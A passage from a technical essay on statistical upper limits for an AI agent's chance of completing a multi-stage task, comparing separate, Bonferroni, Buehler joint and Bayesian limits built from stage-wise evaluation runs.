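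Either estimate can also be much too high or much too low. Suppose the agent passes each of four stages 1% of the time, and so completes the task once in 100 million attempts. With ten runs per stage, Laplace's rule overestimates the completion rate by a factor of about 7,000 on average, and Jeffreys's by about 900. If the agent passes a stage 20% of the time, it still has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs. Both estimates for that stage are then well below the true rate, so neither can serve as an upper limit.

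Winkler and colleagues doubt that any prior is neutral here. Both the Laplace and the Jeffreys prior put half their probability on success rates above 50%, which is absurd for an event that people expect to be rare. Among the symmetric priors they consider, the 95% credible limit after ten failures ranges from almost zero to 23.8%. They prefer to use real prior knowledge. In their example of a new contrast agent for X-rays, with no serious reactions in 167 patients, the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent's known risk lowers this to 0.11%. Most of that reduction comes from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, and a sceptical reader of a safety case could reject the corresponding assumption about a new AI model. In a chain of stages, the same difficulty arises for each prior.

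### The cap from a single stage

Completing the task means passing every stage, so the full-task success probability cannot exceed the success probability of any one stage. An upper limit for the hardest stage is therefore also an upper limit for the whole task, with no multiplication needed. If all 10 attempts at a stage fail, the upper limit on the full-task probability is 30.8%, and if all 100 attempts fail, it is 3.6%.

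The cap doesn't require the stages to be independent. In the earlier example of a hidden factor, multiplying the two rates gave 1%, but the correct value was 10%, which is what the smaller rate gives. The cap can still fail if the prepared start is harder than the states the agent reaches by itself, or if the agent can skip the stage.

The evaluator will usually pick the stage after seeing where the agent failed. Choosing a limit after seeing the data often invalidates it, but this limit stays valid if runs at different stages are independent. The evaluator can imagine joining the first run from each stage into one attempt at the whole task, the second runs into another, and so on. If all ten runs at one stage fail, all ten imaginary attempts fail. The probability that all ten attempts fail is (1 − p)^10, where p is the product of the stage rates, and it is below 2.5% whenever p is above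 30.8%. If runs at different stages are not independent, the evaluator can name the stage in advance, or divide the 2.5% among the four stages, which raises the limit to 39.8%.

The cap is safe but weak. For the mixed record, it does not use the 18 failures at the other three stages, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,700 failures at one stage.

### What a zero can mean

The 30.8% limit applies to the rate of recorded successes. Ten recorded failures might mean that the agent can pass the stage but rarely does, or that it cannot pass with the tools and budget it has. The environment might also be broken, or the grader might be marking successes as failures.

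A model that fails a task once can often complete it on a later attempt. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave three models up to six tries at computer tasks, with no memory of earlier tries. Plain retries turned 338 of 643 initial failures into successes on one set of simple web tasks, but only 34 of 200 on a set of shopping tasks. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, 28% of the model–task pairs had both successes and failures within the first three valid attempts.

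Faults in the test are also common enough to matter. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the cause is usually a broken task. In one benchmark, the instructions didn't say where to save a script, but the grader checked only one location. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better, but the grader recorded a failure. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, reports a task that scored zero because the benchmark's own grading code crashed. A content filter stopped another task, and the software resent the identical request, then gave up.

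Content filters can stop many runs. In one setting of *Embodied First Exam* (2026), they cut off 108 of the 221 failed attempts by Gemini 4 Argon, but none of the 238 by Kimi 3.1 Pro. This matters for inability claims, which concern the agent without its safeguards. If a filter stopped five of ten runs, only the other five are evidence about ability, and the upper limit rises from 31% to 52%. Even 52% may be too low if the filter tends to stop runs that were making progress. Rerunning the stage with the filter off is better than excluding the filtered runs.

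More runs can resolve only part of this uncertainty. One genuine success proves that the step is possible and that the environment and grader work at least sometimes. Further failures are much weaker evidence. Suppose either the true success rate is 1% or the environment is broken and no run can succeed. Ten straight failures have a probability of 90% in the first case and 100% in the second. It takes about 300 straight failures to make the record 20 times as likely under the broken environment as under the 1% rate. No number of failures can distinguish a broken environment from a step the agent cannot do.

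To check that a task is solvable and that its graders accept at least one solution, Anthropic recommends running a reference solution, a known correct answer, through the graders. A grader that passes this check may still reject other correct solutions. If it accepts only a share s of genuine successes, the recorded success rate is s times the real rate, so the evaluator must divide the upper confidence limit by s. If the grader misses half of all successes, for example, a limit of 30.8% becomes 61.7%.

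### Components that never failed

Reliability engineers routinely face the same problem with failures in place of successes, because their test records often contain none. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes the practice. Before Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station opened, its computerised protection system was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail less than once in 1,000. The regulator recommends 99% confidence, and at that level the exact upper limit on the failure probability after 5,000 failure-free tests is 0.92 in 1,000.

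The international standard for such tests requires test cases distributed like those in real use, independent runs, an adequate way to detect any failure, and more than 100 tests with no failures. In an agent evaluation, close counterparts to the first three conditions are representative prepared starts, a full reset between runs, and a grader that recognises success. Ten runs per stage would be too few to meet the fourth.

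Engineers often cannot test the whole system at once, so Bishop and Povyakalo derive limits from tests of its components. They do not assume that software components fail independently, because different programs written to the same specification tend to share faults. In the worst case, all the components fail on exactly the same inputs. For a redundant system, which fails only if every component does, their limit depends on the total number of tests, regardless of how engineers divide them among the components.

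Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that an agent that must pass every stage has the same logical structure. If its full-task success probability is p, its success rate at each stage is at least p, so forty independent stage runs all fail with probability at most (1 − p)^40. Forty failures therefore give an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, without any assumption about how the stages depend on each other. This is well below the 30.8% from one stage alone, but no lower than the limit from forty failed end-to-end runs. An evaluator has to multiply the stage rates to get a smaller upper limit from the same record.

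## Upper confidence limits for the whole product

The simplest way to account for the multiplication is to compute an upper confidence limit for each stage and multiply the limits. In the forty-failure record, the 97.5% limit at every stage is 30.8%, and the product of the four limits is 0.91%, or about 1 in 110. This is well below the 8.8% limit obtained from forty failures without multiplying. Analyzing the four stages together gives a much lower limit, about 1 in 16,600, from the same record at the same confidence level.

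### Multiplying separate limits

If each stage's limit is at or above that stage's true rate, the product of the limits is at or above the true product. Each limit is too low with probability at most 2.5%, so if the stage estimates are independent, all four limits hold with probability at least 0.975^4, or 90.4%. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, points out that this argument does not establish the requested confidence level for the product, although the actual coverage can be higher. It probably is higher, because limits well above the true rates at other stages can make up for a limit that is slightly too low at one stage.

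An upper limit of 1 in 110 is safe for the forty-failure record, because an agent that completed the task that often would almost never fail all forty stage runs. But the evaluator has no proof that the same rule keeps 97.5% coverage whatever record turns up.

The Bonferroni correction guarantees the confidence level for the product by dividing the permitted error among the stages. If each of four stages is allowed a 0.625% chance of error, the chance that any of their limits is wrong is at most 2.5%. The upper limit for a stage with ten failures then rises to 39.8%, and the upper limit for the product rises to 2.5%, or about 1 in 40. The bound on the error holds even if runs at different stages are not independent, for example because one faulty server affected several of them. If they are independent, a very slightly smaller correction is enough, but it changes only the third digit of the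 result.

Both methods also work when some stages have successes. In the mixed record, the separate 97.5% limits are 81% for five successes in ten, 65% for three, 31% for none and 74% for four. Their product is about 12%, or 20% with the Bonferroni correction. Both are below the 30.8% cap from the failed stage alone, because the limits for the other three stages are below 100% and reduce the product. For the some-success record, the product is 22% without the correction and 32% with it, compared with a plug-in estimate of 1.2%.

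### The joint limit for forty failures

Multiplying separate upper limits gives a loose limit for the product because it allows for bad luck at every stage at once. At a stage with a 30.8% success rate, ten failures in a row have a 1-in-40 chance, and multiplying the four limits allows for this happening at all four stages. A joint limit allows only for the combined results from all stages being a 1-in-40 event.

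Let the stage success rates be p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. All forty runs fail with probability

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10.

A set of rates counts as compatible with the record if this probability is at least 2.5%. The joint limit is the largest product p₁p₂p₃p₄ among all compatible sets.

To find it, take any two stages and write q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂ for their failure rates. The product of their success rates is

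p₁p₂ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) = 1 − (q₁ + q₂) + q₁q₂.

Now replace both failure rates by √(q₁q₂). Their product stays the same, so the record is exactly as probable as before. Their sum gets smaller, because two positive numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So p₁p₂ goes up. Any compatible set with unequal rates can be improved in this way, and the maximum must therefore have all four rates equal. The common rate p satisfies (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, which gives

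p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.81%, and p⁴ = 0.0060%, or about 1 in 16,600.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find the maximum at the same point. Equal rates are the worst case here, so the limit also holds for unequal rates.

To prove coverage, suppose the agent completes the task more often than 1 in 16,600. Its stage rates are then incompatible with the record, meaning that the probability of all forty runs failing is below 2.5%. An evaluator who reports the limit only after forty failures will therefore be wrong in fewer than 2.5% of repetitions. The evaluator has to decide beforehand what to report if a run succeeds, even if that is "no limit".

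When the number of runs differs between stages, the same maximisation makes the odds of success at each stage inversely proportional to its number of runs. Forty failures split 20, 10, 5 and 5 across four stages give an upper limit of about 1 in 8,900, nearly twice the limit from an equal split.

### Buehler's construction for records with successes

Forty failures are the weakest possible evidence of ability, so the calculation needs no other record. For a record with successes, the evaluator must decide which other records are equally weak or weaker evidence. With ten runs at each of four stages, there are 11⁴, or 14,641, possible records, and many pairs have no obvious order. For instance, it isn't clear whether 5, 3, 0 and 4 successes are stronger or weaker evidence of ability than 1, 1, 1 and 1.

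*Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters* (Buehler, 1957) solved the problem for two small rates by first fixing the order of the possible outcomes. The procedure extends to four stages as follows.

1. Before the test, put all possible records in order, from the weakest evidence of a high success probability to the strongest. Ties are allowed, but more successes at one stage and no fewer at the others can never move a record down.
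2. After the test, take any set of stage rates and add up the probabilities of the observed record and of every record tied with it or below it. This sum is the tail probability.
3. Report the largest product for which some set of rates has a tail probability of at least 2.5%.

The argument for coverage is the same as the one just given, with the tail replacing the single record. At the agent's true rates, the records whose tail probability is below 2.5% lie at the bottom of the order and have a total probability below 2.5%. Only those records can produce a limit that is too low. With a single stage and records ordered by the number of successes, the procedure gives the exact Clopper-Pearson limit, as Dinev (2015) notes in *Buehler confidence regions and the comparison of diagnostic tests*.

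Buehler remarked that the problem has many more-or-less reasonable solutions, and that it has a unique one only if one assumes a set of inequalities and asks for the shortest intervals. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) proves the corresponding result for any number of components: no other valid limit that respects the same ordering is tighter. It also notes that the method is hard to compute with more than two components. *On the Optimality and Limitations of Buehler Bounds* (Lloyd and Kabaila, 2003) adds that Buehler's original definition does not work in every case and proposes a slight modification.

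Ordering outcomes by the total number of successes over all stages makes the upper limit easy to compute. Equal rates have the lowest average for a given product, and for a given average they make a total this far below expectation most likely. Equal rates are therefore the worst case again. The mixed record has 12 successes in 40 runs, so the exact 97.5% limit on a common rate is 46.5%, and raising it to the fourth power gives a limit of 4.7% on the product. The some-success record has 14 successes, which gives 51.7% for the common rate and 7.1% for the product. The 7.1% limit is close to the earlier log-scale interval's upper end of 7.6%, but has guaranteed coverage.

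Under the same ordering, one success in 40 runs would give a common rate of 13.2% and a limit of about 1 in 3,300, five times the limit for 40 failures.

### What depends on the ordering

The upper limit can depend more on how the evaluator orders the records than on the data. Suppose the evaluator orders them by their plug-in estimates. Every record with a stage that the agent never passed then has an estimate of zero, so these records tie for last place. An agent that is certain to pass three of the stages and passes the fourth 30.8% of the time has a 2.5% chance of producing one of these records. All the tied records therefore get an upper limit of at least 30.8%, as does every record ranked above them. The table compares this ordering with the others and adds a record in which the agent always passes three stages and never passes the fourth.

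| Successes | Separate 97.5% limits | Bonferroni | Ordered by total successes | Ordered by plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.91% | 2.5% | 0.006% | 30.8% |
| 5, 3, 0, 4 | 12% | 20% | 4.7% | 30.8% |
| 5, 3, 2, 4 | 22% | 32% | 7.1% | 30.8% |
| 10, 10, 0, 10 | 31% | 40% | 58% | 30.8% |

For the forty-failure record, the limits from the two orderings differ by a factor of about 5,000. Both are valid, and each is the tightest possible for its ordering. The limits from ordering by plug-in estimate are looser than separate limits on the first three records. Ordering by the total number of successes gives a loose limit on the last record, because the total includes thirty successes at easy stages even though the agent never passed the hard one.

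The last record also illustrates an oddity reported in *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (Reiser and Jaeger, 1991): the interval set by the confidence bound on a system's reliability can get longer as the estimated reliability rises. When records are ordered by total successes, the agent with 10, 10, 0 and 10 successes has a plug-in estimate of zero and an upper limit of 58%, while the agent with 5, 3, 2 and 4 has a higher estimate and a limit of only 7.1%. This doesn't violate the coverage guarantee, which doesn't constrain how limits for different records compare. But an evaluator who reported both results would need to explain why the agent with the higher estimate has the lower limit.

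No ordering is best for every record. Kabaila and Lloyd (2000), in *When do best confidence limits exist?*, prove that no valid upper limit is better than all others under conditions that discrete data commonly satisfy. For lower bounds, *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (2025) shows that each ordering of the possible samples yields at most one bound that no other valid bound improves on throughout.

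Buehler ordered records by the product of separate limits, each computed at a confidence level equal to the square root of the overall one. Harris (1976), in *A Survey of Statistical Methods in Systems Reliability*, wrote that the right choice of ordering was "by no means clear". Kabaila (2001), in *Better Buehler confidence limits*, proved that in large samples, ordering by an approximate upper limit gives a less conservative result than ordering by an estimate. According to *The efficiency of Buehler confidence limits*, such an approximate limit works best in large samples if its nominal confidence level equals the one wanted for the final result. These large-sample results are only a hint when each stage has ten runs, and Dinev found no systematic study of the choice.

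The evaluator must fix the ordering before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable column of the table afterwards would invalidate the guarantee. Li describes how an evaluator can keep several orderings open by naming them in advance and dividing the permitted error among them, as in the Bonferroni correction. With two orderings, each would get 1.25%, and the limit for the forty-failure record under the ordering by total successes would rise from about 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 8,600.

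An evaluator can avoid the ordering by changing the stopping rule. Hwang (1971), in *Interval Estimation of Functions of Bernoulli Parameters With Reliability and Biomedical Applications*, samples each component until it has failed a fixed number of times, and counts the successes before that. Given the differences between the components' success counts, the distribution of any one count depends only on the product of the rates, so an exact limit can be computed for the product. Suppose an evaluator runs each of four stages until the tenth failure and sees no successes. Hwang's formula then gives a 97.5% limit of about 1 in 720. This is better than separate limits, but 23 times higher than the joint limit for the same forty failures, because conditioning on the differences discards the information that all four counts were low.

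### Redundant systems

Most of these methods come from reliability engineering, where the terms are easy to confuse. A series system works only if every component works. A parallel, or redundant, system works if at least one component works. Hwang gives the example of a manual and an automatic brake.

An agent's success at passing every stage should be compared, as before, with the failure of a redundant system. The formula for a series system's success is the same, but engineers compute a lower limit on that product to show that the system works often enough. An evaluator needs an upper limit to show that the agent succeeds rarely enough. In the engineers' tables, a component's failure therefore stands for the agent's success at a stage, and forty failed runs correspond to forty tests in which every component worked.

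Multiplying stage probabilities tightens upper limits much more than lower limits. If each of four components in a series system passes ten tests out of ten, the 97.5% lower limit on the system's reliability is 0.025^(1/10), or 69%, the same as for one component. This is because the worst case puts all the unreliability into a single component. Li gives the general formula, in which only the smallest number of tests matters. For an upper limit, the worst case spreads the success probability over all the stages, and each extra stage lowers the limit.

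Harris and Soms (1980), in *Optimal Upper Confidence Limits for Products of Poisson Parameters*, computed limits for redundant systems whose components rarely fail. If a component is tested n times and has a small failure probability, its number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean n times that probability. Dividing an upper limit on the product of the means by the product of the numbers of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the probability that the whole system fails.

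For four components with two failures each, the joint 90% upper limit on the product of the means is 150.63. The separate 90% upper limit for a count of two is 5.32, so multiplying the four separate limits gives about 800, or about 2,700 with the Bonferroni correction. For an agent with two successes in 100 runs at each of four stages, the joint limit on the probability of succeeding at all four is about 1 in 660,000, compared with 1 in 125,000 from the uncorrected separate limits.

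Harris and Soms added a constant to each count and ordered the records by the product of the results. The constant could be between 1 and 1.5, and in practice they used 1.1. It breaks the tie among records that contain a zero. They then assumed equal means, solved for the limit, and checked it against an upper bound that allows for unequal means. The two figures agreed for four counts of two, but for five counts of two they could only place the limit between 429.69 and 435.69. Ordering by total count instead would have lowered the limit for four counts of two from 151 to 111.

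Ten runs per stage are too few for the Poisson approximation to be accurate. For the record with forty failures, it gives an upper limit of about 1 in 13,800, while the exact calculation gives 1 in 16,600. The approximation is conservative in this case because it overstates the limit.

In *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability* (1991), Harris and Soms published counterexamples to some earlier results in the general theory, including their own. However, their numerical examples for two-component series systems show that the results hold at the confidence levels people use in practice.

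### Errors in the numerical search

Except in special cases, finding a Buehler limit means searching infinitely many sets of stage rates for the largest product compatible with the record. If the search stops before finding it, the reported limit is too low, and a safety claim based on that limit is stronger than the record supports.

For example, stage rates of 20%, 4%, 5% and 5% are compatible with the forty-failure record, since all forty runs would fail with probability 2.6% at those rates. Their product is 1 in 50,000. An optimiser that got stuck there would report a limit a third of the correct value. Checking that the rates satisfy the 2.5% condition would not reveal the mistake, because they do.

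Li gives the corresponding example for a lower limit on the reliability of a series system, in which two components pass all their tests, six for one and eight for the other. The correct 90% lower limit is 0.1^(1/6), or 0.68129. A search might stop where both components have a reliability of 0.85, which satisfies the condition and gives 0.7225. But if the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's reliability is 0.72, and all fourteen tests succeed with probability 11.3%. A rule that reported 0.7225 after such a record would therefore have a coverage of at most 88.7%, below the nominal 90%.

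Li's remedy is to divide the space of possible rates into cells and compute bounds that hold throughout each cell. The program discards a cell only after showing that nothing in it could change the answer, and it splits the remaining cells further. The reported limit allows for everything in the remaining cells, so it is valid even if the user stops the program early, though looser than it could be. For the fourteen successful tests, the certified limit is 0.68128, compared with 0.51090 from separate 90% limits and 0.41738 with the Bonferroni correction. When the components pass only four of six and seven of eight tests, the three limits are 0.31508, 0.19784 and 0.14362, respectively.

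The program took about 280 milliseconds on the hardest of Li's four test problems, but none of them had more than two components, and Li names the number of dimensions as the main unresolved difficulty. Four stages with ten runs each would be a much larger problem, so it is useful in practice that algebra can identify the worst set of rates in some cases, such as when all forty runs fail or when outcomes are ordered by total successes.

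### How much the joint limit can support

The joint limit can support strong claims from few attempts. If the agent fails all nine attempts at each of four stages, the limit is about 1 in 11,100, which is enough to support a claim that the agent completes the task less than once in 10,000 attempts. Supporting the same claim with end-to-end runs would take about 36,900 failures with no successes.

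An agent that is safe by this standard will still often pass at least one of the 36 runs. If it passes each stage 5% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 160,000 attempts, which is 16 times rarer than the claim requires, but the probability that it fails all 36 runs is only 16%. With a 2% success rate at each stage, that probability is still only 48%. The limit is therefore most useful for agents that hardly ever pass any stage. An evaluator who expects a few successes should choose an ordering in advance and plan for more runs.

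More troubling, the limit depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. With forty failures spread evenly over k stages, the worst common rate is 8.81% for any k, and the joint limit is 8.81% to the power k. The table compares the three methods for the same forty failures.

| Stages × runs | Joint limit | Separate 97.5% limits | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 40 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
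| 2 × 20 | 1 in 129 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 × 10 | 1 in 16,600 | 0.91% | 2.5% |
| 8 × 5 | 4 in a billion | 0.55% | 4.8% |
| 40 × 1 | less than 1 in 10^42 | 36% | 98% |

Cutting each of the four stages in half, with five runs on each half, lowers the joint limit from 1 in 16,600 to about 4 in a billion. With forty tiny stages and one failure at each, the joint limit is too small to be credible for a real agent. Separate limits improve a little at first as the stages are divided, then get worse, because one or two runs give almost no information about a single stage.

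The algebra is correct in every row. If a task consists of forty steps and an agent completes it once in 10,000 attempts, its average success rate per step must be high, and forty failures in forty runs would be extremely unlikely. Finer stages therefore provide stronger evidence, as long as the evaluator runs the agent from each new prepared start. Relabelling old runs isn't enough, because a run that failed in the first half of a stage provides no information about the second half.

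The upper limit depends mainly on the transport assumption, which each additional cut applies at one more point. The assumption implies that an agent that has just passed seven stages is no more likely to pass the eighth than one that starts at the eighth. This is hard to believe for stages a few commands apart, because an agent that has found the right approach will usually continue with it.

The joint limit can be far too low if the hidden factor described earlier makes an agent pass every stage in some attempts and none in the others. If the factor is favourable in 8.8% of attempts, forty runs from prepared starts all fail with probability 2.5%, yet the agent completes the whole task in 8.8% of unaided attempts, however many stages the evaluator defines. With four stages, that completion rate is nearly 1,500 times the joint limit.

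## Bayesian posteriors for the product and the weight of the prior

For the forty-failure record, Phuong and colleagues reported a credible limit just below 1 in 2,700, which is six times the joint confidence limit of 1 in 16,600. The credible limit depends on a prior as well as the runs. Their prior has a moderate effect with four stages, but with twenty stages the same kind of prior can put the upper limit at 33% for an agent that passed every run.

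### From stage counts to a distribution for the product

The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each stage success rate a uniform prior, independent of the others.
2. After x successes in n runs at a stage, update the prior to the posterior, the distribution of the rate given the data. Its density is proportional to θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x), which is the beta distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1).
3. Draw one random value from each stage's posterior and multiply the values.
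4. Repeat step 3 many times and sort the products. The upper credible limit is the value that 97.5% of them fall below.

*Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024) recommends the same simulation to reliability engineers because the exact distribution of a product of beta variables is hard to work with. *Point and Interval Estimation of Series System Reliability Using Small Data Sets* (Willits, 1994) reports that programs for the exact formula are numerically unstable, and describes a shortcut that replaces the product's distribution with a single beta distribution of the same mean and variance. For the forty-failure record, the shortcut gives a limit of about 1 in 2,100 instead of 1 in 2,700, so simulation is worth the small extra effort. The simulated limit has a standard error of about 4% with 10,000 draws and 0.4% with a million.

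The posterior mean is the product of the stage means, so it needs no simulation. The stage means are the same as Laplace's estimates, so for forty failures the posterior mean is again 1 in 20,736. The posterior distribution is very skewed. A small probability of much higher rates pulls the mean above the median, which is only about 1 in 140,000.

| Record | Plug-in estimate | Posterior mean | 97.5% credible limit | 97.5% confidence limit (ordered by total successes) |
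|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty-failure | 0 | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 16,600 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.58% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Some-success | 1.2% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 7.1% |

The credible limit is the lower of the two for the records with successes and the higher one for the record without any.

### Why the two limits differ

The confidence limit is the largest product compatible with forty failures, and its calculation uses no prior. The credible limit averages over all sets of rates, weighting each set by both the prior and the data.

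Independent uniform priors give a probability of about 1 in 1,700 to sets of rates low enough to be compatible with forty failures. Observing the forty failures raises this probability to 58%, which leaves 42% on sets of rates that the confidence calculation excludes. The same posterior gives a probability of about 17% that the agent completes the task more often than once in 16,600 attempts. This does not contradict the confidence limit, because the limit is not a probability statement about this agent's rates.

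The credible limit has 97.5% coverage only on average over the prior, so, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out, that coverage is not guaranteed at any fixed set of rates. For some agents the coverage is higher. An agent with a success rate above 1 in 2,700 on the task would fail all forty runs less than 0.3% of the time, so after this record the credible limit is more cautious than a 97.5% confidence limit needs to be.

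For other agents the coverage is too low. Suppose an agent always passes three of the stages and passes the fourth 23% of the time. In 7% of repetitions it fails all ten runs at the hard stage, and the upper credible limit is then 22.5%, below the true rate. Coverage is therefore 93% instead of 97.5%. The uniform prior causes this error because it gives a stage with ten passes in ten runs a posterior mean of 11/12, so three perfect stages together count as only 77%.

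### The limit without any data

The pull towards failure grows with the number of stages, and it is easiest to see before there are any runs. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that −ln θ exceeds s is the probability that θ is below e^(−s), which is e^(−s). So −ln θ has a standard exponential distribution. The negative logarithm of the product is the sum of k independent variables of this kind, and such a sum has a gamma distribution with shape k and density

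s^(k−1) e^(−s) / (k − 1)!

The product is high when this sum is low. For four stages, the sum is below 1.09 with probability 2.5%, so the 97.5% upper limit on the product is e^(−1.09), or 34%. The table gives the upper limit for other numbers of stages, both before any runs and after the agent passes ten runs out of ten at every stage.

| Stages | Mean with no data | 97.5% limit with no data | 97.5% limit after passing every run |
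|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 34% | 91% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8% | 65% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 33% |

With twenty stages, an evaluator who has never run the agent could report a 97.5% probability that it succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts. This result rests only on the assumption that each stage's success rate is as likely to be low as high, independently of the others, which makes it almost certain that several stages are hard.

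The last column shows a more serious problem. An agent that passes all 200 runs at twenty stages gets an upper limit of 33%, and no other record gives a higher one. If an agent completes the task more than a third of the time, the limit is therefore too low in every repetition, so coverage is zero for the agents that evaluators most need to detect.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, describe how a flat prior can be fine for each of many quantities but bad for a combination of them. In their example, many normal means are each observed once with variance 1. The flat prior gives a sensible answer for each mean, but the posterior for the average of their squares concentrates sharply around a value that is too high by 2. Vague priors have the same flaw and can be more dangerous, because they always produce a legitimate-looking posterior, even where a flat prior would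 visibly fail.

The problem also matters for AI risk models that extend beyond agent tests. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and an interval for each. They then fit distributions to the answers and combine random draws from them. They argue that this method can support confident claims about the whole scenario. But a step that rests on expert opinion alone has a prior and no data to update it. If the experts' distributions are wide and the draws are independent, a scenario will tend to get a lower probability simply because it has more steps.

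### Priors set on the whole product

One remedy is to choose the prior for the whole product first and work back to the stages. Zoh, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The negative log-gamma prior distribution for Bayesian assessment of system reliability*, do this with a distribution that keeps its form under multiplication. A rate θ has a negative log-gamma distribution if −ln θ has a gamma distribution. Sums of independent gamma variables with a common scale are again gamma, and their shapes add up. A uniform rate has shape 1, so k stages with shape 1/k each have a product that is exactly uniform. The prior density for each stage is proportional to

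(−ln θ)^(1/k − 1).

This removes the ceiling on the upper limit. If an agent passes ten runs out of ten at each of twenty stages, the posterior for the product is the same as after ten end-to-end successes with a uniform prior. The upper limit is then 99.8% instead of 33%. Splitting a stage in two also leaves the prior on the whole task unchanged if the stage's shape parameter is divided between the two halves.

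The drawback is that the 97.5% credible limit for the forty-failure record loosens from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 1,100. The posterior mean also rises, from 1 in 20,736 to about 1 in 7,700.

An evaluator may object to what this prior implies about single stages. With four stages, the prior mean for each pass rate is 84%, and the prior gives an 89% probability that the agent passes any given stage more than half the time. Few people would believe this of a stage that every earlier model failed. The prior is not neutral about the whole task either. Because it is uniform on the product, it gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's success rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a claim that the agent cannot do the task, this error is on the cautious side, which is a reason to accept it. *Using the negative log-gamma distribution for Bayesian system reliability assessment* (Zoh, 2012) also gives methods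 for setting the parameters from quantiles supplied by experts, so the whole-task prior does not have to be uniform.

Engineers tried to get the same result with beta priors much earlier. In the Air Force report *Selection of Prior Distributions for Bayesian Reliability Assessment*, Halverson (1973) looked for component priors that would give the system's reliability the mean and variance of a uniform distribution. For four equal stages, each prior is approximately Beta(1.29, 0.24). Halverson treated the uniform prior as no data, so this prior corresponds to about −0.76 failures, and he objected that a component cannot have worked more often than it was tested. He also showed that giving two components in series different priors does not avoid negative counts. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Beta(1.29, 0.24) is a valid probability distribution and the negative count only means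 that it favours high rates more than the uniform prior does.

### Priors chosen by a formal rule

Jeffreys's prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), is the usual alternative for a single rate. *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (2023) notes that in models with one parameter, it is the only prior whose credible limits match their nominal coverage to first order in large samples. But applying it to each of four stages does not give the product this property. For forty failures, Jeffreys's prior gives a credible limit of about 1 in 30,000, which is one-eleventh of the limit under the uniform prior and even lower than the confidence limit.

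Berger and colleagues know of no multi-parameter example in which they would recommend the general form of Jeffreys's rule. In one of their examples, three observations are spread over 1,000 categories, with two in one category and one in another. The rule adds half an observation to every category, so the two categories that contain all the data together get only 0.8% of the probability. They recommend adding about 1/1,000 to each category instead, which raises that share to about 75%. Using a prior with shape 1/k for each of k stages follows the same principle, since each prior's weight shrinks as the number of stages grows.

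A more ambitious approach is to look for a prior whose credible limits for the product itself have the right coverage. This leads to a differential equation. For k stages with equal numbers of runs, one solution is proportional to

√(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / [(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θₖ)],

where aᵢ is again the odds against passing stage i. With one stage it reduces to Jeffreys's prior. With several, it does not split into a separate prior for each stage, so the stage rates are no longer independent. If the numbers of runs differ, aᵢ/nᵢ replaces aᵢ, and the evaluator's prior opinion of the agent then depends on how many runs they plan at each stage. If the agent passes every run at some stage, the posterior has infinite total weight and gives no limit at all. The coverage property also holds only in large samples, which is little comfort with ten runs and no successes.

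Reference priors, which statisticians construct so that the data influence the posterior as much as possible, raise similar difficulties. *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) objects that these priors require an analytical calculation of the Fisher information, a measure of how much the data reveal about each parameter, and that different quantities of interest generally need different priors. An evaluator might therefore need separate priors to set limits for the whole task, its first half and each stage.

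Fertig (1972), in *Bayesian Prior Distributions for Systems with Exponential Failure-time Data*, considered systems that fail as soon as one component does, with exponentially distributed times to failure. He proved that no component priors chosen independently of the current data reproduce the best classical confidence bounds. His theorem covers failure times, not counts of passes, but it gives reason to doubt that any choice of stage priors would make Bayesian and classical limits agree.

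### Reporting the no-data limit

The simplest safeguard is to keep the uniform priors and report the no-data limit next to the result. For the forty-failure record, a reader would see that the limit was 34% before the runs and 0.037% after them. For a task with twenty stages, the reader would see that the limit was 5 in a million before any runs and know to distrust the final result.

A high no-data limit does not prove that the prior is harmless. With Jeffreys's prior at each of four stages, the no-data limit is 47%, which looks more cautious than the 34% from uniform priors. But after forty failures, the Jeffreys limit is one eleventh of the uniform one. This happens because the prior's shape near zero, which hardly affects the no-data limit, has a large effect once all the runs have failed.

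Reporting results from several priors is therefore more informative. For forty failures, the limits range from about 1 in 30,000 with Jeffreys's prior at each stage to 1 in 1,100 with a uniform prior on the product. The highest limit is the safest basis for an inability claim, although someone still has to decide which priors to include.

Informed priors can narrow the range if the information is good. Willits simulated 32 systems of five or ten components in series, with each component tested four or ten times, and concluded that Bayesian limits were better if one could be confident that each prior mean was within 20% of the true reliability. Otherwise, Willits recommended a classical method. Evaluators of a new model will rarely know a stage success rate that well. If the true rate is 5%, the uniform prior's mean of 50% is ten times too high.

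### Adding end-to-end runs

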